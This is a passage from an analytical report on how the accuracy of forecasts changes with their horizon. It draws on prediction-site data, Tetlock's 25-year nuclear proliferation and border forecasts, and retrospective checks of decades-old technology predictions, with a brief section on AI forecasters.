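Charles Dillon's analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities used much of the same PredictionBook data but grouped the forecasts by horizon. Dillon also calculated the score the forecasters would have expected if they had been perfectly calibrated. Bolder forecasts have a lower expected score. For example, 10% forecasts that come true 10% of the time average 0.09, while 40% forecasts that come true 40% of the time average 0.24.

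| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

Forecasts made more than five years ahead had the best scores, but the last column hardly changes. Scores improved at long range because people made bolder forecasts, which the outcomes mostly justified. This would make sense if the longer-range questions were easier.

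On Metaculus, by contrast, forecasts made further ahead were worse. The community forecast scored 0.151 within a year of the outcome, 0.167 at roughly one to two years and 0.169 beyond that. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dillon counted a long Metaculus question in each time band it passed through. The Metaculus figures therefore partly compare earlier and later forecasts on the same questions, and niplav also found that earlier forecasts on the same question were worse.

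Experience made much more difference than horizon. PredictionBook users who made only one forecast had an average score of 0.245, barely better than answering 50% every time, while those who made more than 100 averaged 0.153 at similar horizons. That gap is about four times the gap between the shortest and longest horizons. The 76 most active users made 68% of the forecasts, so the overall figures mostly describe a small group of enthusiasts.

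Dillon found one error that did grow with the horizon. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the gap was larger for more distant events. Dillon calculated corrections using half of the PredictionBook forecasts from users who had made at least 25. A forecast of 50% became 45% if the horizon was under a year and 32% if it was over five years. The corrections only roughly fitted the other half of the data, and Dillon advises against relying on the exact numbers. But their direction seems reasonable, since most questions ask whether something will happen, and people may be reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible event when it has years to occur.

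### How the choice of questions hides the decline

People may choose different kinds of questions for different horizons, which can make accuracy appear to improve as the horizon lengthens even when it is getting worse.

Imagine a site with questions about close contests, such as elections, and about slow changes, such as whether a country's population will pass a certain figure. On both kinds of question, the average Brier score is 0.04 worse at three years than at three months. But users ask mostly about close contests at short range and slow changes at long range.

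| Kind of question | Three months ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Close contests | 0.20 (80 questions) | 0.24 (40 questions) |
| Slow changes | 0.04 (20 questions) | 0.08 (60 questions) |
| All questions | 0.168 | 0.144 |

The overall score improves from 0.168 to 0.144 even though forecasters got worse at both kinds of question, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Both niplav and Dillon suggest that it may explain the PredictionBook results. niplav's comparisons support this, because forecasts on a given question were less accurate when made further ahead, while forecasts on longer-running questions were slightly more accurate. But niplav suspects that differences between questions are too small to explain the whole result.

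A second bias arises because analysts can score only the questions that have resolved. Suppose users ask 100 questions, each about whether a particular event will happen within ten years, and 30 of the events will happen, three each year. If the site closes a question as soon as its event happens, then after four years 12 questions have closed, all with the answer "yes". A forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance was perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score so far is 0.49, while a colleague who said 90% each time has a score of 0.01. Once all 100 questions have closed, her score will be 0.21 and his will be 0.57.

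This bias is a serious problem on a young site. The longest-range Metaculus forecast in niplav's data was made less than four years ahead, so any ten-year question in that sample must have closed early. The bias also strengthens Dillon's finding about overprediction, because closing questions early makes events look more common than they are.

One remedy is to compare forecasts made at different times on the same question, as niplav did, but this tends to exaggerate how much insight fades with distance in time. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and the time left for it to happen shrinks every day. Suppose each of many events has a 20% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly over the days. A forecaster who knows only this will say 20% at the start and expect a Brier score of 0.16. Halfway through the year, she will know which events have already happened,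 and she will give each of the others an 11% chance. Her expected error across all the questions is now about 0.09, more than 40% lower, although she has learned nothing new about what causes the events.

Tetlock's original design avoided some of these problems. He chose the questions himself and asked many of them at two horizons, so his experts couldn't pick easier subjects for the distant dates. The modest decline in accuracy he found between short and long range is therefore better evidence than the apparent improvement on PredictionBook. The comparison is still imperfect, because his long-range group included some questions with no short-range equivalent, and a longer period can itself make change more likely.

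### AI forecasters

AI systems now compete with people in forecasting tournaments, but mostly over similarly short horizons. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell apart, with the AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and the humans slightly ahead elsewhere. An AI from the company Preseen had recently come third in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. The essay adds that there is less evidence on how AIs do on long-term questions or on events that would affect all of society.

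So far, we can only compare AI forecasts of distant events with other forecasts. In response to a question from Astral Codex Ten, two AI forecasters put the chance that the rate of colds will halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three may have used the same public information and made the same mistakes.

AI could still make it easier to study how accuracy changes with the forecasting horizon. One of the systems took five minutes and $8 to answer the question about colds, so researchers could cheaply collect thousands of forecasts on matched questions with deadlines one, three, five and ten years away. They would no longer depend on the questions hobbyists had chosen to ask, though they would still have to wait for the outcomes.

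Such a study could also help explain why accuracy falls. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom the essay quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. If AI forecasters pull well ahead of people on questions a few months away but not on questions five years away, much of the error at five years is probably due to chance. If they pull ahead at both horizons, part of the decline Tetlock measured came from his experts' limitations.

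## Expert forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock also asked some people for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues scored them after the last came due in 2022. Few people expected anyone to show skill 25 years out, so the questions were a low priority. Tetlock asked them only occasionally, and the small groups who answered did so in a hurry. The answers are still valuable because the forecasters gave probabilities for dozens of similar events 25 years in advance, and we now know what happened.

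### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it up. Most candidates were countries with a past or present weapons programme, or the means to start one. The list also had an entry for terrorist groups and other non-state actors.

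The 1997 group answered 40 more questions about borders. Some asked whether part of a country would break away, and others whether the boundary between two countries would move.

In 1988, four of the 13 forecasters counted as nuclear experts because they said they had spent a good portion of their careers on the subject. In 1997, forecasters counted as experts if they rated their own expertise at 4 or 5 out of 5, which the instructions reserved for people who had written on the topic. Of the 34 forecasters that year, 11 counted as nuclear experts and nine as border experts. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, so they were harder to outperform than the general public.

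Everyone spent roughly a minute per country and chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When some complained that the scale was too coarse for unlikely events, the researchers told them to round down to 0 if the true figure seemed closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of the answers were 0.

### Error at 5, 10 and 25 years

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. No other candidate had become a declared nuclear power by 2022. Both groups were asked about Pakistan and North Korea, and the 1988 group was also asked about India. The correct answer was therefore "yes" for one of the 42 nuclear questions at 5 years, four at 10 years and five at 25.

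The table gives average Brier scores. Border experts and non-experts had the same scores to two decimal places, so they share a column.

| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Nuclear non-experts | Base rate, nuclear | Border forecasters | Base rate, borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

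Everyone's error was greater at 25 years than at 5, but the questions had also become harder. On both subjects, the error of someone who knew only the base rate rose by about 0.08. The border forecasters' error rose by 0.09, so nearly all of that increase may be due to more borders having changed. The nuclear experts' error rose by only 0.03.

Rounding makes it difficult to calculate skill from such small numbers. A score reported as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, which is a large difference when the benchmark is also about 0.02. We can calculate the benchmark exactly from the number of events, but the forecasters' scores are rounded, so we can only give a range for their skill.

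| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Nuclear non-experts | Border forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −8% to 35% | −51% to −8% | 28% to 39% |
| 10 years | 59% to 71% | 25% to 36% | 31% to 41% |
| 25 years | 48% to 57% | 19% to 28% | 11% to 17% |

All of them still beat the base rate after 25 years, though the border forecasters lost more than half their skill between 10 and 25 years. The nuclear forecasters did worst against the benchmark at 5 years. Only one of the 42 answers was "yes" at that point, so a rule that gave every candidate a 2% chance was very hard to outperform.

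### Telling events from non-events

The next table shows the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't, which is a simple measure of discrimination.

| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Nuclear non-experts | Border experts | Border non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.58 − 0.03 = 0.55 | 0.38 − 0.05 = 0.33 | 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25 | 0.37 − 0.04 = 0.33 |
| 10 years | 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58 | 0.44 − 0.06 = 0.38 | 0.37 − 0.06 = 0.31 | 0.46 − 0.07 = 0.39 |
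| 25 years | 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63 | 0.52 − 0.13 = 0.39 | 0.37 − 0.14 = 0.23 | 0.41 − 0.14 = 0.27 |

On nuclear weapons, both the gap and the error grew with the horizon. The wider gap doesn't mean that the experts forecast better over 25 years than over 5. People give higher probabilities when an event has longer to happen, which can widen the gap, and the events differ from row to row. The 5-year figure for nuclear events comes entirely from the 1997 group's forecasts about Pakistan.

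The AUC avoids the first of these problems because it depends only on how forecasters rank the cases. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report that the nuclear experts' AUC fell from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell more steeply, from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had dropped to about 0.5 within roughly a year, but the organisers had left out the easy cases.

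Some of these figures rest on little data. According to the reply, a decision-maker who acted whenever the nuclear experts' 5-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only proliferation event in that period, and only 11 experts had forecast it, so 82% means that nine of the 11 gave it at least a 30% chance.

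Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons. When experts gave a candidate more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The experts also overestimated proliferation less than non-experts did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study. On borders, experts had no advantage, and both groups gave probabilities that were slightly too low on average. The tendency to expect too many events, which Dillon found on two public forecasting sites, is therefore not universal.

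Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, and it helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, which tries to combine the different things people know, usually did better than a simple average at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly ahead at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement at 25 years comes mostly from random error, which averaging cancels out, and less from some people knowing things that others don't.

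### A result that rests on a few countries

The reply also gives average 25-year forecasts by country, combining 1988 and 1997. Five countries stand well apart from the rest.

| Candidate | Experts | Non-experts | Declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
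| The other 18, on average | 4% | 8% | No |

The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the base rate mostly because the experts knew that countries like Sweden and Brazil were very unlikely to build a nuclear bomb. Much of that knowledge was available to anyone who read the news.

We can roughly estimate how they did on the harder cases from these averages and the spread of individual answers. On the nine questions about the five countries at the top of the table, the experts' Brier score was about 0.20 and the non-experts' about 0.29, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. So the experts still had some skill after 25 years, though around 20% rather than 50%, and the non-experts had none. These nine questions produced more than four-fifths of the experts' total error.

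In a similar check, Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts stay ahead whether "hard" covers only the three countries that went nuclear, those three plus Iran, or those three plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The three-country result proves little, because when every event in a set happened, whoever gave the highest probabilities scores best. The wider sets are better tests, since experts could lose points on them by giving high probabilities to countries that did not go nuclear.

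The sample is also smaller than it appears in the statistical tests. The experts' advantage over non-experts is highly significant if the results are treated as 126 separate comparisons, but they come from 42 questions, each at three horizons. Across all horizons, the answer was "yes" ten times, and five of those were for Pakistan. Much of the evidence for expert foresight therefore depends on Pakistan's decision to test nuclear weapons in 1998.

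The border results are based on somewhat more events, with nine changes after 25 years. But three of them involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia, and one war or collapsing state can change several borders at once.

### What the zeros hide

The many zeros worsen Brier scores only slightly. If a forecaster believes an event has a 4% chance and rounds it to 0, her expected score rises by 0.0016. But the zeros make it harder to tell whether people understood how risk accumulates.

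On average, forecasts rose by 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year horizon and by another 8 points from 10 to 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's longer-range answers with what the compounding formula would give if the 5-year risk stayed constant. The answers differed from the formula's results by 8 points on average, and from a simple sum of the risks by 10. People who started at 10% or more usually raised their estimates by less than the formula implied, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. The nuclear experts' answers were closest to the formula's results.

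Answers that started at 0 are harder to interpret. A constant risk of 4% every five years compounds to 8% over ten years and 18% over 25, which a consistent forecaster would have recorded on the study's scale as 0, 0.1 and 0.2. But compounding her first answer of 0 always gives 0, so her later answers would look inconsistent with it.

The scale also means that the study provides little evidence about very small probabilities. The two median estimates of human extinction from AI at the start of this report, 3% and 0.38%, would both have been recorded as 0.

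### Scoring histories that didn't happen

Experts' scores depend on how events turned out, and some events could easily have gone differently, so Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts under several imaginary histories. They measured the nuclear experts' advantage as an effect size, which is the average difference in score divided by how much that difference varies between questions. The effect size was 0.40 when forecasts were scored against what actually happened.

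They and the colleagues they consulted thought only Iran's case could plausibly have turned out differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly, to 0.43, because they had rated Iran as more dangerous than the generalists had. If weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, everyone's error would have risen sharply and the advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. The later reply is more pessimistic and says the advantage would vanish fast if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond".

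The border results were also fairly stable. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent, the experts still did no better than the generalists. They also tested disputed outcomes. Counting the contested border between China and India as changed raised the 25-year error from 0.15 to 0.17 for both groups.

These exercises test whether the results hold under a few different outcomes. They can't show how likely those outcomes were, and the researchers judged what was plausible in 2022 informally and with hindsight.

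### Extending the curve to 100 years

Nobody in the study forecast proliferation or border changes beyond 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless estimated how accurate such forecasts would have been, by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years:

Brier score at horizon t = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

The curve starts at 0, on the assumption that forecasters know the present, and can never exceed 1. The constant α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On this projection, just after 50 years border forecasters would do no better than if they had answered 50% to every question. Nuclear experts would still do comfortably better than that after 100 years.

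Each curve has only three points, so small changes have large effects. The border curve reaches 0.25 at about 50 years if it is drawn through only the rounded scores for 10 and 25 years, and at about 68 years if it is drawn through those for 5 and 25 years.

The 50% guess is also a weak benchmark. A curve through the nuclear experts' scores at 5 and 25 years reaches 0.11 at 100 years, far better than the 0.25 that a 50% guess would score. But if no other candidate became a nuclear power in that time, the base rate would stay at 12%, and someone who forecast that rate for every candidate would score 0.10, so the experts would have no skill by comparison. If proliferation continued at the earlier pace, about 40% of the candidates would have nuclear weapons after a century, the base-rate score would be 0.24, and an error of 0.11 would be impressive. The curve doesn't show which of these will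 happen.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting warning shots, within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows each average forecast and the constant yearly hazard that would produce it.

| Horizon | Experts | Yearly hazard | Non-experts | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
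| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts were much less worried than the non-experts about the next decade, but the two groups had almost identical views of the next century. Individuals within each group disagreed widely. The experts' averages are consistent with a roughly constant hazard, while the non-experts' averages imply a hazard that falls over time. This doesn't necessarily mean the non-experts reasoned badly, because their averages would show the same decline if a few of them believed in a high constant hazard and the rest in a low one.

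There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts had the better scores at 10 and 25 years, but someone who had said 0% would have beaten them. One history isn't enough to distinguish a small risk from a large one that we were lucky to escape. Even if the risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years.

One war would have reversed the ranking of experts and non-experts. If it had broken out by 2007, the experts' combined Brier score for the two horizons would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73. If it had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a single ill-timed nuclear war could always make the best forecasters lose their top ranking.

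For catastrophes, they recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens much more severely than the Brier score does. If a war breaks out, forecasters who said 1% and 5% get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 3.0. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but it doesn't make an unresolved forecast easier to check.

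The forecasts also depended heavily on people's general views. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of war. Views on deterrence mattered more at longer horizons, accounting for about 30% of the variation in forecasts at 10 years and 59% at 100. Expertise made almost no difference at 100 years, so the experts' better record so far can't help anyone choose between the two groups' estimates for the century.

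Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, cite the 50-year forecasts as earlier evidence on nuclear risk. They describe 29% and 30% as medians, although the original study gives them as averages. Their own survey asked about a much larger event, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median forecast was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. The specialists were more worried this time, but the 1997 results can't show which group is right, because the question was different and nobody had selected the 1997 generalists for their accuracy.

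### How the two camps read the results

Tetlock and colleagues call people who consider long-range forecasting futile "radical sceptics" and their opponents "meliorists". Meliorists can point out that the nuclear experts beat both the generalists and the base rate, even though they had only about an hour, a crude scale and no help. Earlier evidence for such skill was anecdotal.

Sceptics can reply that the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of being right. Tetlock and colleagues accept this, and attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Sceptics can also treat the nuclear result as luck, since experts showed no advantage on the border questions, which were about half of the total.

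The study can't show how far either camp should move, because neither had committed to a prediction beforehand. As an illustration, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a sceptic might expect an effect size of 0 for expertise beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. The observed 0.40 would then severely embarrass the sceptic but only mildly surprise the meliorist. However, they proposed these numbers after seeing the result, and no sceptic had agreed to them.

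The three commentators were more interested in why expertise helped on one subject and not the other. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, argues that experts have an advantage when causes are moderately regular, because everyone can predict the outcome if the causes are very regular and nobody can if they are too irregular. This middle range would fit nuclear weapons, which require particular materials and technology, better than borders, which change for many different reasons. Treisman adds that distant outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than near ones, and gives the effect of economic development on democracy as an example.

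In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast also thinks that nuclear programmes are technical enough that a well-informed newspaper reader could misjudge them, whereas border disputes are easier to follow. He takes the border result as a sign that expertise is overrated. He questions the yes-or-no format because it leaves out the conditions under which a good theory of politics predicts an outcome.

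In *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, Solingen (2024) suggests that the generalists relied too much on the theory that states without reliable protectors will eventually arm themselves. Tetlock and colleagues find some support for this in the country averages. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts to six of the eight non-nuclear countries at risk under the theory, such as Japan and Saudi Arabia. But the difference for those eight averages about 4 percentage points, about the same as for the 12 other candidates. The generalists may simply have been less sure which countries they could rule out.

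In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues say they suspect that the high scores came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually good forecasters. They propose a new tournament, running from 2024 to 2049, in which some generalists would get a checklist of what a country needs to build a bomb and what might stop it. If these generalists then did as well as the experts, it would show that part of the experts' advantage was knowledge that others can quickly learn. The organisers would need to predict in 2024 which questions will look difficult in 2049. They would have to avoid questions as easy as whether Norway will go nuclear, as well as too many questions about cases like Iran, where they expect expertise to make almost no difference.

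## Old forecasts of technology and society checked decades later

Tetlock and his colleagues had to wait 25 years for their results. Researchers can avoid the wait by checking predictions published decades ago. They collect predictions with dates attached, judge each one right or wrong, and compare the share of hits at different horizons. This gives them hundreds of long-range forecasts on many subjects. But the original forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so researchers usually have to report hit rates instead of Brier scores. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, hit rates range from 14% to 76%.

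### Four studies and their hit rates

The 14% comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Each forecast named a year and counted as a hit if it was off by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late, and a twenty-year forecast six.

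*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, of the forecasts Fye and colleagues checked, 38–39% of those up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14% of the longer ones. It adds that Fye and colleagues left out horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers only the second decade. The same research group also checked 1,055 technology forecasts for a 2012 report, and short-range forecasts again did better than longer ones.

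Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts only. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the UN. Under the same 30% rule, the hit rate this time did not fall with the horizon. It varied more by subject, from 18% for economic forecasts to 41% for population forecasts.

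Two other studies looked at predictions for a single year. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists judge their accuracy.

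| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counts as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | Up to 10 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| | | 11–20 years | Same | 14% |
| Mullins | 47 | 10 years | Same | 34% |
| | 128 | 11–20 years | Same | 33% |
| | 260 | Over 20 years | Same | 36% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
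| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Technology exists by 2020 | 76% |

### How the judging rule changes the result

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full credit if, by 2020, a working system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use even as an experiment. Fye and colleagues used the 30% rule. If someone predicted in 1995 that a device would appear in 2020, that rule requires it to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A device that appears in 2005 is therefore a miss for Fye and colleagues but a hit for Kott and Perconti, while one that appears in 2025 is a hit for Fye and colleagues but a miss for Kott and Perconti. Inventions that arrive much earlier than predicted therefore lower the hit rate Fye and colleagues report and raise the one Kott and Perconti report.

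Kott and Perconti also made the forecasts bolder than their authors had intended. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some field, they shortened this to say that it would be. Some statements on their list contradict each other, such as one that electromagnetic guns will not be available on ground or air platforms and another that one will operate on an aerial gunship. No forecaster believed both, so the 76% measures the accuracy of a body of literature rather than any person's foresight.

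By an even more generous standard, the paper counts 89% of the statements as correct because they pointed to a promising direction in which research has advanced and continues. That standard would also count a 1960s forecast of fusion power by 2000 as correct, even though fusion power had not arrived by then.

These differences matter less when researchers compare subjects within one study. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for forecasts of technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that computing was already becoming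 steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967.

Forecasters may have understood those trends, but the pattern could also arise without any insight. If most ideas in computing eventually work and most ideas in medicine don't, someone who predicts that everything will work will be right more often about computing. This objection is weaker for the study by Fye and colleagues, because forecasters there also had to get the date roughly right.

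### What a random guess would have scored

Mullins concludes that forecasts at every horizon were more accurate than an uninformed guess. The benchmark imagines an event that is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span, which is the longest forecast in the sample (36 years) plus the largest error that Mullins kept (23 years). A ten-year forecast has a seven-year target, made up of the named year and three years on each side, so its chance of a hit is 7/59, or 12%. In general, for a horizon of t years, the chance is

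(1 + 0.6t) / 59

Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, this gives 21%, the figure Mullins uses throughout. But the study contains no forecasts shorter than ten years, and the average over horizons from 10 to 36 years is 25%.

The chance of a lucky hit also rises with the horizon, because the target gets wider.

| Horizon | Actual hit rate | Hit rate by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
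| 11–20 years | 33% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 36% | 23–38% |

The ten-year forecasts were right almost three times as often as guesses would have been. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were right at most about one and a half times as often as guesses, and at the longest horizons perhaps no more often. So the flat hit rate in Mullins's study is consistent with a substantial loss of skill as the horizon lengthens.

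That conclusion depends on the 59-year span, which is arbitrary. If the event could happen at any time in a 100-year span, a guess 33 years ahead would succeed 21% of the time instead of 35%, and the long-range forecasts would again look clearly better than chance. The span also affects how Fye and colleagues' 14% compares with chance. With a 59-year span, guesses at horizons from 11 to 20 years would succeed 13–22% of the time, so 14% looks no better than chance and probably worse. But with a 100-year span, they would succeed only 8–13% of the time, so the forecasters did better than chance.

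Mullins's statistical test also can't support the claim that every forecasting method beat guessing. It checks only whether a method did significantly worse than the 21% expected from guessing, and Mullins counts any method that didn't as having done better. Forecasts based on expert opinion passed with 10 hits out of 58, or 17%. Mullins ran the test after removing 12 forecasts with very large errors, all of them misses. In an appendix version with all 435 forecasts, expert opinion has 9 hits out of 61 and does significantly worse than guessing by the usual 5% standard. But nearly all of these expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so they are poor evidence about experts in general.

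Random guessing is even harder to define when someone claims only that a technology will exist by a certain date. About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations had arrived by 2000. The table compares this share with four possible benchmarks. The last two use invented figures because nobody has collected real ones.

| Benchmark | Share correct | Kahn and Wiener's 45% looks |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin to decide whether each item on their list will exist | 50% | Slightly worse |
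| Predict that nothing on their list will exist | 55% | Worse |
| Pick 100 ideas at random from 1,000 in the technical press, of which 200 will work | 20% | Much better |
| Pick 100 ideas at random from those that already have a prototype, of which 60% will work | 60% | Worse |

The coin toss is a poor comparison because it can only be used to guess which items on an existing list will come true. Kahn and Wiener had to choose the items themselves, and most of their skill, if they had any, was in that choice. To measure that skill, we would need to know what share of the ideas they could have picked came true.

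### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each of the 100 innovations on their main list, one could find a responsible opinion giving it a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with the book's list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That implies chances of 17% to 83%, so they presumably gave each innovation on the main list a chance above 83%.

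If the forecasters gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% arrived, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers that a "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%. The score would then be 0.29, still worse than answering 50% every time.

This shows poor calibration, but Kahn and Wiener may still have been able to tell likely innovations from unlikely ones. They also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000. It would be evidence of this ability if the main list had a much higher hit rate than the 25 less likely innovations, and the radical list had the lowest. The 45% comes from the main list alone, so it isn't evidence either way.

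### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky draws a similar distinction between being overconfident and being unable to predict anything interesting. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. The economist Tyler Cowen warned against looking only at people who became famous for being right. So Karnofsky chose three writers famous for their science fiction and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

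Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Difficult predictions |
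|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

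The figures are less certain than they look. Arb marked 14 of Asimov's predictions as ambiguous, and his overall hit rate is 35% if they count as misses and 56% if they count as hits. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This makes the data almost useless for studying how accuracy changes with distance in time.

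The difficulty ratings are also suspect. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than overall, when one would expect them to do worse. With so few predictions this may be chance, but the scorers also knew which predictions had come true and may have rated those as more difficult.

Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and that other people could reasonably judge the same predictions differently. The software engineer Dan Luu separately reviewed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, looking for the techniques that led to accurate predictions. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that he considers their record "overall quite bad" and thinks this counts against current attempts to predict the long-run future. Both reviewers tried not to pick people for their successes, but Luu chose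 professional futurists, who may attract attention by being bold, while Karnofsky chose novelists, who can earn a living without making serious predictions.

Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 and 2019. The ten-year predictions were split about evenly between true or weakly true and false or weakly false. Among the twenty-year predictions, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. This is a cleaner comparison of horizons than most, because the forecaster and the starting date are the same. But Kurzweil expects change to come fast, so his predictions for 2019 may simply have been more extreme.

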